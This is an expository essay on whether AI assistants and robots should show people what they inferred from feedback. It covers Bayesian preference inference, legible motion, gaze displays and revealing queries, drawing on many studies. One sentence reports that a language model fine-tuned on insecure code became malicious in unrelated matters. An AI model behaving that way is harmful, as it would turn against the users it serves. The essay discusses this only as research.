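# Should learning systems report back what they inferred from each piece of feedback?

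## What is there to report, and why might a person need to see it?

People increasingly teach machines what they want by reacting to them. Someone guides a robot arm along a path, keeps one of two drafts from a writing assistant, or gives a chatbot's answer a low rating, and the system adjusts its later behaviour. Such a system learns from feedback, which includes corrections, ratings, choices, demonstrations and comments. The person who gives feedback is the teacher, even if they aren't trying to teach. A person whose job is to check the system is usually called an overseer.

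Feedback seldom states in full what the person wants, so the system has to infer it. The person normally can't see what the system inferred. A report is any signal that shows them the inference, such as a sentence, a robot's movement, a question, or a notice on a screen. The case for reports depends a good deal on how often the inference is wrong, and there is a simple reason to expect that it often will be.

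### One choice, two readings

Suppose an assistant drafts two versions of an email, and the user picks A, which is shorter and more formal than B. The user may want short emails or formal ones. Suppose also that the assistant starts with a probability of 50% for each explanation, and that a person of either kind would have been equally likely to pick A. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, the assistant multiplies each starting probability (the prior) by the probability of the choice under that explanation (the likelihood), then rescales the products so that they add up to one. Because the likelihoods are equal, both probabilities stay at 50%.

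Now the assistant says, "I take it you want shorter emails," and the user says no. If this user answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, they would say no with probability 0.95 if they want formality and 0.05 if they want brevity. Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05), so the probability of "wants formal" rises to 95%. This assumes there are only two candidates. If a third candidate, that the user wants both, has the same prior and fits the choice equally well, the same "no" raises "wants formal but not short" to about 90%.

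The problem also arises outside email. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the path passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was too busy with the cup to show that it matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a starker case from a video game. The coin that the player should collect always lies on the right in training, so "run right" and "get the coin" fit the training data equally well.

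When people see someone make a choice, they easily dismiss most implausible explanations for it. In an example from *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a student picks Brown University over Penn State. People would infer that the student probably likes small classes, not that the student prefers names early in the alphabet. The paper points out that the standard statistical model of choice instead treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. Some of the resulting inferences are harmful, as when a language model trained to write insecure code became malicious in matters unrelated to code.

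More feedback helps only if it distinguishes between the possible accounts of what a person wants. Ten further choices in which the shorter email is also the more formal one would leave the assistant at 50%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that several accounts can remain consistent with a data source even when the data are infinite. The same paper notes that this ambiguity is harmless if every remaining account leads to the same outcomes. In the email case, it does no harm while all the short drafts are also formal, but it starts to matter when the assistant writes something short and chatty. Such cases may not be rare. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues optimised behaviour against a wrongly learned objective. This tended to push the system out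 of the range of its training data, where it scored well on the learned objective and badly on the true one.

Even when a system correctly infers a preference from a choice, it may not know where else that preference applies. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) simulates a user whose tastes differ between kinds of document. An email to a friend may well call for a different style from an email to a colleague, so a system that learns "wants formal" from one email could be wrong to apply it to the next recipient.

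Asking people for their preferences at the outset would only partly avoid this. *PersonaMail*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted email writing, found that people cannot always put into words the many factors that shape their writing, and it proposes saving those factors as reusable instructions. Asking can also miss things that people reward. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings of AI responses was length, which the survey of their priorities had not mentioned. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points. This is a correlation, and longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted, but it makes the 95% in the email example seem too high. A rater who hears "I take it you like long answers" might sincerely say no while continuing to reward them, and it is not obvious whether the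 system should believe the rater's answer or the ratings.

### Rewards, choices and beliefs

Researchers usually write what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches those wishes. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of features. For the emails, the features could be shortness and formality, with A scoring 1 on both and B scoring 0 on both. A user who wants only shortness might have a weight of 2 on shortness and 0 on formality, and a user who wants only formality would have the reverse. With either set of weights, A gets a reward of 2 and B gets 0.

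To learn from a choice, the system also needs a model that turns rewards into probabilities. The common one assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and that they slip more often when the options are close:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R is the reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the option with the higher reward. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 2 in A's favor, the probability of picking A is about 88%. That probability is the same under "wants short" and "wants formal", which is why the choice could not distinguish between them.

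The formula applies to many kinds of feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats corrections, demonstrations, praise, punishment and the decision to switch a robot off as choices from a set of options. Praise, for instance, counts as choosing what the robot did over what the person had expected of it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same scheme to teaching, selecting the feedback and training environments that reveal the most about the reward. Developers of language models fit a version of the formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to human choices between answers. This produces a reward model, a network that serves as the reward function for another model. Its training data record which answer won but, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, not which qualities decided the choice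 or how much each one counted.

A careful learner assigns a probability to each reward function the person might have, and revises those probabilities with every new item of feedback. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which these probabilities can be computed exactly. A simulated traveller, one of 624 possible, picks one of three flights in each of five rounds, according to hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and cost. An ideal assistant that applies Bayes' rule picks the traveller's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, so it is still wrong about one time in five even though its reasoning is perfect and the traveller's choices are consistent.

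Real learners do worse. People who played the assistant went from 39% to 47%, and most of the language models that Qiu and colleagues tested, now old, barely improved after the first round. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often fall back on assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. *BayesBench* (2026) found that smaller models adapted too little to the evidence, while larger ones could overshoot when the evidence was skewed.

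A worse problem arises when the right answer is missing from the system's list of candidates. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that a robot's features will usually fail to match the ones a person cares about. Imagine an email assistant that can count words but has no measure of formality, so its only candidates are "wants short" and "wants long". With weights of 2 and −2, the choice of A moves it to 88% for "wants short", and a second such choice moves it to 98%. But the user wanted formality all along. The assistant's probabilities would not reveal the mistake, and asking questions only when in doubt would not help, because the assistant has little doubt. A report might still expose the mistake, since the user can object to "you want shorter emails" without knowing the feature list.

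### What the teacher gains by knowing

A teacher who can see the learner's belief can also pick better lessons. A user who knew that the email assistant was split 50% and 50% would see no point in choosing between another short formal draft and long casual one. If the user instead chose a long formal draft over a short casual one, the assistant would move to 88% for "wants formal" in one step. Machine teaching researchers call the speed-up from such knowledge the adaptivity gain. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) compares a teacher who observes the learner's current hypothesis at every step with one who must prepare the whole lesson in advance.

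Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulated the effect in a kitchen, where a robot must help a human cook one of four recipes without knowing which one she wants. When the human acted as an expert and ignored what the robot was inferring, the pair cooked the right meal 46% of the time. When she took the robot's belief into account, and the robot interpreted her actions accordingly, they succeeded 97% of the time. Both the human's actions and the robot's way of reading them changed, so the gain can't all be attributed to better teaching. The researchers also simulated the human and assumed that she could work out what the robot believed. A report is one way to give a real person that information.

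The evidence from real people is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Merker and colleagues asked 12 participants to give a robot corrective demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot act on what it had learned so far, or after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. On a normalised measure of the robot's subsequent performance, naming the feature produced an average gain of 0.021, while the other two conditions produced small losses of 0.018 and 0.016. Watching the robot was no better than having no guidance. The effects are small, however, and the explanation always named the right feature, which could not be guaranteed with a deployed robot.

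Teachers who get no report still form beliefs about what a system has learned. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* found that people who got no explanation of an image classifier tended to assume it would classify images as they would. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In several, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness still led people to exaggerate their movements and adjust their timing to help it. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned, and note that repeatedly deploying the robot reveals only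 part of what it has learned.

### What a report can be about

"What the system learned" can mean the inference from a single item of feedback, the running estimate after many items, or the resulting behaviour. These can differ. Suppose the email user has twice chosen a short casual draft over a long formal one, which puts the assistant's estimate at 98% for "wants short". The third time, the user picks the long formal draft. Taken alone, that choice favours "wants formal", but the running estimate drops only to 88% for "wants short", and the next email is still short. The assistant could honestly report "Your last choice suggests you like formality" or "I still think you mostly want short emails", or it could show a sample of the next draft. A user who saw only one of these could easily misjudge the other two.

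The gap between estimate and behaviour also appears inside trained models. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) returned to the flight task and used simple classifiers to decode a small language model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity. How closely the decoded beliefs matched the ideal ones did not predict how close the model's choice probabilities were to ideal. One version of the model, trained on the correct answers, held information about the traveller that it did not use in its recommendations. The decoding is imperfect, but the result is a reason to be wary of predicting what a system will do from a statement about its estimate. Inferring the estimate from the system's recommendations is no safer, because different beliefs can produce the same recommendation.

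Reporting an inference also differs from explaining a decision. "I kept this email short because it is going to a busy person" explains one draft but may reveal nothing about what the assistant inferred from the user's earlier choices. *RewardExplainer* (2026) deals with explaining decisions. It looks for reasons why a reward model preferred one response to another, including bad ones such as needless length. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) deals with reporting inferences, where a robot tells a person its current understanding of the reward function so that the person can correct it. An explanation can also report an inference if the decision rests on a learned preference and the explanation mentions it. But a wrong inference can go unused for months before any decision depends on it, and until then no explanation of a decision would reveal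 it.

### From report to correction

People have this problem with each other and have ways of handling it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the process in which speaker and listener try to reach the shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. The speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. "Uh huh" is weak evidence because it shows only that the listener thinks they have understood. Repeating the content back is stronger evidence. In one of their recorded conversations, a caller gives an address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the listener repeats "forty-one", and the caller immediately corrects the last digit.

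Clark and Brennan also distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by it. The same distinction applies to feedback. An assistant that replies "You preferred email A" shows that it registered the choice. If it replies "I take it you want shorter emails", it also shows how it interpreted the choice, which is the part likely to be wrong. But grounding takes effort from both sides, and people put in only as much as the purpose seems to require.

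A report improves the system's behaviour only if four conditions hold. The report must match the inference that will guide later behaviour. The person must understand it, but "shorter" might mean fewer words to the assistant and fewer paragraphs to the user. The person must also notice that the inference is wrong, which someone skimming may not do. Finally, the correction must change the system. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 66% of wrong inferences would be corrected.

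The email calculation assumed all four. With equal priors, the probability of "wants formal" after a "no" equals the reliability of the answer, so a "no" from a user who is right 70% of the time raises it to 70%, and a "no" from one who answers at random leaves it at 50%. If the user who is right 95% of the time carelessly answers "yes", the probability of the false reading, "wants short", rises from 50% to 95%.

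The last link, from a person's correction to a change in the system, is easy to overlook because the person may have no way of checking it. Wojtowicz and colleagues include it by feeding people's edits of the stated inferences back into the preference model. It was missing from some of the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, where people kept correcting robots whose behaviour was fixed in advance. The robots' responsiveness hid the fact that the corrections had no effect.

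## Can a robot show what it inferred by how it moves or looks?

People who steer a robot arm or hand it objects are usually watching it already, so if its movement showed what it had inferred, they could find out without reading a screen or answering a question. Habibian and colleagues call this implicit communication and contrast it with explicit signals, such as a display that highlights the places a robot has learned to reach. But robots normally take short, efficient paths, and an efficient path towards one object can look the same at first as a path towards the object next to it.

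### Legible and predictable motion

A robot that moves as people expect doesn't always make its intentions clear, though roboticists tended to assume it would. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that predictability and legibility can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. People expect a diary to be in its owner's everyday scrawl, which may be hard for anyone else to read.

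Their model assumes that observers expect efficiency and consider a path exponentially less likely the less efficient it is. To guess the goal, the observer compares how much of a detour the motion so far would be for each object. Suppose a green object and a red one are each 40 cm from a robot's hand and about 12 cm apart, and the robot is reaching for the green one. If the hand moves 10 cm straight towards the green object, it has 30 cm left to green and 30.6 cm to red, so the move is no detour for green and a 0.6 cm detour for red. If both objects are equally likely at the start, the hand is assumed to finish by the shortest route, and each extra centimetre divides a path's probability by e, Bayes' rule gives the green object a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. If the hand instead moves 10 cm at an angle away from the red object, it might have 31 cm left to green and 33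 cm to red. The detours are then 1 cm and 3 cm, and the probability of green is 88%. The second path is slightly longer and less expected, but it makes the goal clear sooner.

A score for a whole movement averages this probability over time and gives early moments more weight. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, write it as

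Legibility = ∫ P(g* | motion up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where g* is the true goal and f(t) is larger at the start. Their planner can produce motion anywhere between deliberately ambiguous and highly legible, since ambiguity may pay against an adversary, but they tested it only in simulation and without human observers.

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits how surprising a robot's path can become. Within that limit, more exaggerated paths made the goal easier for novice users to identify, but beyond it, the motion confused them and they became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

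### From the robot's goal to the user's

In these studies, the robot knows its goal and the observer does not. When a robot learns from a person, the person knows the goal, so the robot needs to show what it believes that goal is.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this step for systems in which a person with a motor impairment steers a robot arm and the robot adds its own movement towards the goal it has inferred. In the paper's example, a user reaches for a tissue near a cup. The robot has correctly inferred the tissue, but its help moves the arm towards both objects, so the user can't tell which one it inferred and keeps steering. If the robot had inferred the cup, the user might not find out until the arm veered off.

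The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule after each push of the joystick. It uses a choice model much like the one in the email example, in which users mostly pick moves that bring the arm closer to their goal for little effort. Liu and colleagues then apply the same model to the robot's own moves. For every move it could make, the robot computes how likely a user who wanted the inferred goal would be to make that move. It compares this with the likelihood under the rival goal that fits the move best:

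score = ln P(move | inferred goal) − ln P(move | best-fitting rival)

A move with a likelihood of 0.6 under the inferred goal and 0.2 under its rival scores ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. With likelihoods of 0.50 and 0.48, the score is only about 0.04. A negative score means the move is more likely under the rival. If an observer reasons with the same model and starts undecided between the two goals, one move that scores 1.1 raises the probability of the inferred goal to 75%, and one that scores 0.04 raises it to 51%. Scores add up over successive moves, so about 27 of the ambiguous moves give as much evidence as one clear move.

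The robot also has to get to the object. It therefore picks the move with the highest value of

λ × score − distance left to the inferred goal

where λ sets how much legibility counts. Suppose that moving directly would leave the arm 40.0 cm from the tissue and score 0.04, while a slight swerve would leave it 40.3 cm away and score 1.1. At λ = 0 the robot ignores legibility and moves directly. At λ = 1 the direct move is worth about −39.96 and the swerve −39.2, so the robot swerves. In this example it would do so at any λ above roughly 0.28. The robot considers only directions within a cone around the direct path, which should rule out the wildest detours.

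The robot's share of the movement also reflects its confidence. In the simulation, the user's input made up 60% of the combined movement while the robot's probability for the most likely goal was below 60%. Close to the goal, the user's share fell as that probability rose, to 40% at a probability of 80% and 20% at 100%. If the user let go of the stick, the robot took over entirely.

### What users could tell

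In the simulation, 20 participants steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance (λ = 0), participants said the robot had understood them in 38% of trials. They correctly named the target it had inferred in 54%, which is close to guessing. Both figures rose to 96% at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 10. Ratings of the collaboration were no better at λ = 10 than at λ = 5, and some participants found the higher setting overly assertive.

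Liu and colleagues then gave 15 participants a real robot arm and two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance cut participants' effort at the controls by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. That seems worthwhile for someone who finds steering tiring. Because of the safety risk, the researchers did not stop the arm to ask participants what it had inferred, so the drop in effort is indirect evidence that they understood the arm.

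Neither study directly tested cases where the robot was confident but wrong, which is when a report would matter most. The high scores in the simulation don't settle the question, because participants who assumed the robot was right could name the inferred target by naming their own. Liu and colleagues point out that legible, forceful help could make a wrong belief both more noticeable and harder to ignore. A user who saw at once that the arm was going for the cup might have only a fifth of the control to stop it, although pushing the other way should also lower the robot's confidence. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines the separate question of how legible motion affects the corrections people give.

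The problem is also easier with only two targets. Suppose a lamp stands on the other side of the tissue, so a swerve away from the cup heads towards the lamp. If the likelihood of the swerve is 0.5 under "wants the lamp", the swerve's score falls from 1.1 to ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. *Through the Clutter* (2024) examines this difficulty in a user study with a real robot, comparing legible motion in cluttered and uncluttered scenes.

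### Showing the teacher the next guess

A robot that learns by watching demonstrations has no motion of its own to make legible. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019), the learner instead predicted the teacher's next move in a task that involved sorting objects into bins. Whenever the teacher picked up an object, the learner indicated the bin where it expected the object to go. The teacher then put the object in the right bin, so every example also tested the learner. The learner moved towards its guess at a speed proportional to its confidence, so it moved at 90% of full speed when it was 90% confident.

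In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects from an inner ring into the nearest bin and objects from an outer ring into the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught the task first without predictions and then with them. The effect of the predictions depended on what was wrong with the learner at the start.

Some learners began with a biased prior, a strong inclination to put everything in the nearest bin. Teachers who saw the predictions gave these learners more outer-ring examples, and the learners sorted better. Other learners began with a uniform prior, meaning no initial preference between rules. Teachers who saw the predictions judged more accurately what these learners had learned, but the learners did not sort any better or worse.

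The remaining learners had no feature representing shape, so they could never learn the outer-ring rule. With these learners, the predictions led teachers to give more examples, and the learners' final performance was lower than without predictions. But the teachers ended up with a more accurate view of what the learner could do with outer-ring objects.

Like the email assistant that has no measure of formality, this robot lacked a feature it needed. The report exposed the flaw, but the teachers at first kept teaching a rule that the robot could not learn. The extra examples may have done harm because the robot had to fit them using the features it had. Recognising the flaw would have been more useful if the teachers could also have added the missing feature. Practice could explain some of the improvement elsewhere, since the round with predictions always came second, but not why only the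 learners with a biased prior did better.

Learners that moved at a fixed speed learned just as well as those that showed their confidence through speed, although their teachers tended to overestimate how well the learners knew the outer-ring rule.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the biased-prior task with 17 students and a PR2, a large two-armed robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected. They did not tell the students what the gaze meant, and only nine worked it out. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or nodding to show it had understood. The nine gave more outer-ring examples and their robot learned more, while the other eight showed neither improvement. But those eight also reported that the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. Almost nobody noticed that the head turned at different speeds.

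The groups are small, and people who could interpret the gaze may have been better teachers anyway. Still, the result suggests that people can feel better informed by a report they have misread. Explaining the gaze beforehand would probably have helped, since the online learners stated their guesses openly and had no such problem.

### Gaze, lights and displays

Newer work also gives reason to doubt how much a robot can communicate by gaze alone. In *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes*, Rüppel, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) had ten people play a word-association game with a small humanoid robot, which looked mostly at the player in one round and mostly at the board in the other. When the robot proposed a word, players took about 1.38 seconds to look at that word in both rounds. The sample was small, and players may have needed to search the board for the word wherever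 the robot was looking.

Gaze becomes more informative when the robot also shows what it is looking at. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) built a robot whose on-screen eyes display a mirror image of the object it is attending to. Their experiment comes closest to testing the case that Liu and colleagues left out, because they made the robot misunderstand two of every three instructions. It might pick up the wrong object or put the right one on the wrong plate. The 33 participants had to say "stop" when they saw a mistake, and nobody had told them what the eyes were for. They stopped wrong actions after 9.47 seconds on average with the mirror images and 10.32 seconds with ordinary eyes.

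The average gain of less than a second is modest, but a larger one may be possible. When the robot had chosen the wrong plate, its eyes showed that plate long before its arm moved there. The earliest anyone stopped this mistake was at 4.3 seconds with the mirror images and 14.1 seconds without them. Krüger and colleagues observed that most participants seemed to notice the wrong plate early but waited for the arm to confirm it. Waiting was reasonable, since a robot may look at a plate merely to scan the table. The researchers expect people to intervene sooner once they know the robot better, but they have not tested this. They also do not report how often participants stopped correct actions, so it is unclear whether the mirror images would cause needless interruptions.

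*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several channels on the same robot. In the study, 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot and chose from six possible answers what it would do next. The table gives the approximate share of correct predictions.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
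| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken words | 82% |
| Written words | 88% |

The study's design favoured words. The robot's text could almost repeat one of the answers, such as "turning left" for "turn left". The researchers enlarged the display so that viewers could see it, but had not optimised the body movements for legibility. The robot was also conveying its own next action, which is easier to put into two words than a belief about what someone wants. Adding a second signal to spoken or written words did not improve accuracy.

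Body movement roughly tripled viewers' accuracy, but their confidence in their answers fell slightly, from about 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. By contrast, the students who misread the PR2's gaze felt informed when they were not. So asking people whether a nonverbal report was clear is a poor way to find out whether they understood it. The high intuitiveness ratings that Liu and colleagues obtained with the real arm warrant some caution for the same reason.

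Displays can also go on the part of the robot that matters to the person. *Mirror Skin* (2025) proposes using a robot's surface as a screen that shows which part of someone's body the robot is about to touch. Augmented reality could show similar information, but it requires extra hardware.

### Showing the right thing

Even motion that people read correctly is of little use if it reveals something they don't need to know. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) studied people and a robot passing each other in a hallway two metres wide. Most earlier work on legible navigation had tried to reveal where the robot was going, which is obvious in a corridor. Pedestrians there need to know which side the robot will pass on.

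Forty-five participants walked back and forth past the robot under five control methods. The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the participant and robot settled on a comfortable passing distance. When the robot's motion made its destination legible, they settled 0.08 seconds before, no better than the 0.28 seconds for a robot that made no attempt at legibility. When the motion showed which side to pass on, they settled between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds before. Participants also rated the robot most competent when it adapted the side to their movements.

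The adaptive methods come closer to reporting an inference about a person. In one, the robot predicts which side the pedestrian will choose and visibly takes the other. Part of the benefit could come from the robot getting out of the way. But a version that picked a side at random and stuck to it also resolved encounters earlier than the robot without legible motion, so showing the side early seems to help even when the robot doesn't yield.

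A second group of 45 participants walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They still settled on a side earlier when the robot's motion was legible, although they no longer rated the methods differently. Motion can evidently influence people who are paying little attention to it, which is an advantage over written text. But adjusting one's path is much simpler than recognising that a robot has misunderstood a preference.

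Like explanations of decisions, motion can reveal only inferences that affect what the robot is doing at the time. In the coffee-cup example, a robot that has learned to avoid laptops and one that has not will move identically across a table with no laptop on it. This may partly explain why watching the robot did not help the teachers in the study by Merker and colleagues. A robot could seek out situations that reveal the difference, but carrying coffee towards a laptop is risky if the robot has not learned to avoid laptops.

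Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that a robot should make itself understandable mainly through its motion, with other signals as a supplement. Where motion can't resolve the ambiguity, they recommend that the robot give way or ask.

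## Can a question also serve as a report?

When a robot or an assistant asks what someone wants, the question can reveal what it has learned so far, without any extra display. If an email assistant shows a user a short draft and a long one and asks which is better, the user can guess that it is unsure about length. In a similar example from the review by Habibian and colleagues, a robot learning to assemble a chair shows a person two movements that pick up the same leg but put it in different places. The person can tell that the robot has learned to grasp the leg but not where the leg goes. But systems usually choose questions for what the answers will teach them, and such questions can mislead the person about what the system has learned.

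### Choosing the most informative question

A learning system usually picks an active query by expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the system's uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, in bits. A belief split evenly between two possibilities has an entropy of one bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero.

Information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

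The email assistant is evenly split between "wants short" and "wants formal". A choice between a short formal draft and a long casual one leaves the belief at 50%, so the gain is zero. A choice between a short casual draft and a long formal one moves the belief to 88% one way or the other. An 88% belief has an entropy of 0.53 bits, so the gain is 0.47 bits. The assistant calculates the gain for every pair of drafts it could show and asks about the pair with the highest gain.

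A question with two possible answers can't give a system more than one bit of information on average, because the system doesn't know which answer will come. A teacher can exceed that limit, as Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) explain in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, because the teacher knows the right answer and can pick an example that rules out more than half of the remaining possibilities. In the paper's simulations, teachers who knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own questions. So a system that asks good questions but doesn't show the teacher what it believes may still learn more slowly than it could.

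### How a good question misleads

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that puts away dishes. It has learned from earlier answers where to stack them but is uncertain how high to carry them. In each question, it shows two movements and asks which is better.

Movements that differ a lot in height get the clearest answers. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to put a weight of 2 or −2 on height. Under the choice model from the email example, the robot gains 0.47 bits by asking about two movements that differ by a full unit of height, but only about 0.04 bits if they differ by a quarter of a unit. The robot therefore shows one movement that stays near the table and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and so never stacks them. It can allow for the stacking when it interprets the answer, unless stacking matters so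 much to the person that it settles the choice. But the person sees that the movements also differ in stacking, and concludes that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

To avoid this, the robot has to predict what the person will conclude. Habibian and colleagues use two numbers to describe what the robot has learned about each feature. The robot draws many reward functions from its belief, works out the best movement under each one, and calculates the mean and spread of each feature across those movements. The mean shows what the robot would do now, and the spread shows how unsure it is. For the dish robot, distance from the stack might have a mean of 0 and a spread of 0, while height has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3.

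The model then assumes that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. The probability that a robot asks question Q is proportional to

exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the means and spreads of the features in the options shown, and z lists the means and spreads that describe the robot.

Suppose the misleading question shows stacking distances of 0 and 1 and heights of 0.1 and 0.9. The stacking distances have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, and the heights have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.4. The squared distance from this question to the robot's real state is 0.51, compared with 0.01 to the state of a robot that is also unsure where to stack, with a mean and spread of 0.5 for stacking distance. If the constant of proportionality is the same for both, the unsure robot is about 1.6 times as likely to ask this question. A person who starts undecided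 would then put 62% on the robot not knowing where to stack after one such question, and 82% after three. If both movements stack the dishes and their heights are 0.2 and 0.8, the person would instead put 82% on the truth after three questions.

A question that only reveals can waste the answer, however. The robot could show one movement that starts low and ends high and another that starts high and ends low. The person would see that it was unsure about height, but the average height is the same in both, so neither answer would teach it anything. Habibian and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the question with the highest value of

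information gain + λ × the person's probability for the robot's true state

where λ sets the importance of revealing. In the dish example, a good compromise is to show one movement that stays low and another that starts high but comes down in time to stack the dishes. As the robot learns, there is less information left to gain, so its questions become more revealing even though λ stays the same.

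In simulations with λ = 1, the robot learned about as fast as one that maximised information gain alone. The simulated people could infer no more about what the robot had learned from purely informative questions than from random ones, but they could infer nearly everything from the combined questions. That result partly followed from the setup, because the simulated people interpreted the questions using the same model the robot used to choose them. An online survey gave the result some support, as 50 people watched sets of three revealing questions and correctly judged which of three features the robot was unsure about.

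### A gap nobody mentioned

Habibian and colleagues then compared purely informative questions with combined ones in person. Ten people taught a robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects, answering eight questions per task. Each person used both kinds of robot without knowing which was which. They rated the combined questions as easier to answer, more revealing and better focused. Their ratings of the behaviour the robot finally learned did not differ significantly between the two. With only ten people, this is weak evidence that the robot learned equally well from both.

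A second study directly tested whether people understood the robot, which high ratings don't establish. Ten new participants taught the robot to put away a cup. It had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to use, and whether to place the cup at the front or the back. The researchers had secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up, whatever the participants answered. After twelve questions, participants rated how well the robot had learned each of the three preferences.

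With purely informative questions, participants did not notice that the robot had not learned their preference about the cup. They were equally undecided about whether it had learned the cup, the shelf and the position, although it had learned the last two. With the combined questions, they recognised that the robot had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. The differences between the two kinds of questions were significant for all three preferences.

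This is probably because the informative questions kept varying everything, so the cup did not stand out. The combined method favours options that agree on the shelf and the position but show different cups. Someone who has answered a dozen such questions has good reason to suspect that more answers won't help, and could stop teaching or look for a fault.

This is stronger evidence than most of the studies of robot motion provide, because it compares what people believed with what the robot had learned, and includes a failure that nobody had told them about. Participants in both conditions answered the same number of questions, so the difference can't be due to one group spending longer with the robot. But the robot could not learn which cup to take, so it presumably stayed uncertain about the cup, and its questions could show that uncertainty. The study did not include a robot that had confidently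 settled on the wrong cup, a mistake its questions might not have revealed.

Ten people who each try both methods are enough to detect a large effect, and this one evidently was large. But ten is too few to estimate how often people in general would miss such a gap, or how much the questions would help in a harder task. The participants were also young, with an average age of 25, and had only three preferences to track. Habibian and colleagues expect that questions that convey everything at once may stop working as the number of preferences grows.

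The same ten people also taught a version of the dish-stacking task in which they could stop and deploy the robot whenever they thought it was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, participants answered all twelve and never deployed it, whereas with the combined questions they deployed it after about six, half as many. However, the robot did become ready in this task, so the result doesn't rule out that revealing questions would also lead people to deploy a robot before it is ready.

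If a question must teach the robot something, only part of its content can inform the person. Mirenzi and Admoni separate these two purposes. Their learner shows the teacher two table settings with the better one marked. For example, it marks the setting with the cup to the right of the plate to show that it has already learned to put the cup there. The learner can choose a pair that summarises its own belief, or the pair that best corrects what it thinks the teacher wrongly believes about it. The teacher then chooses what to teach next.

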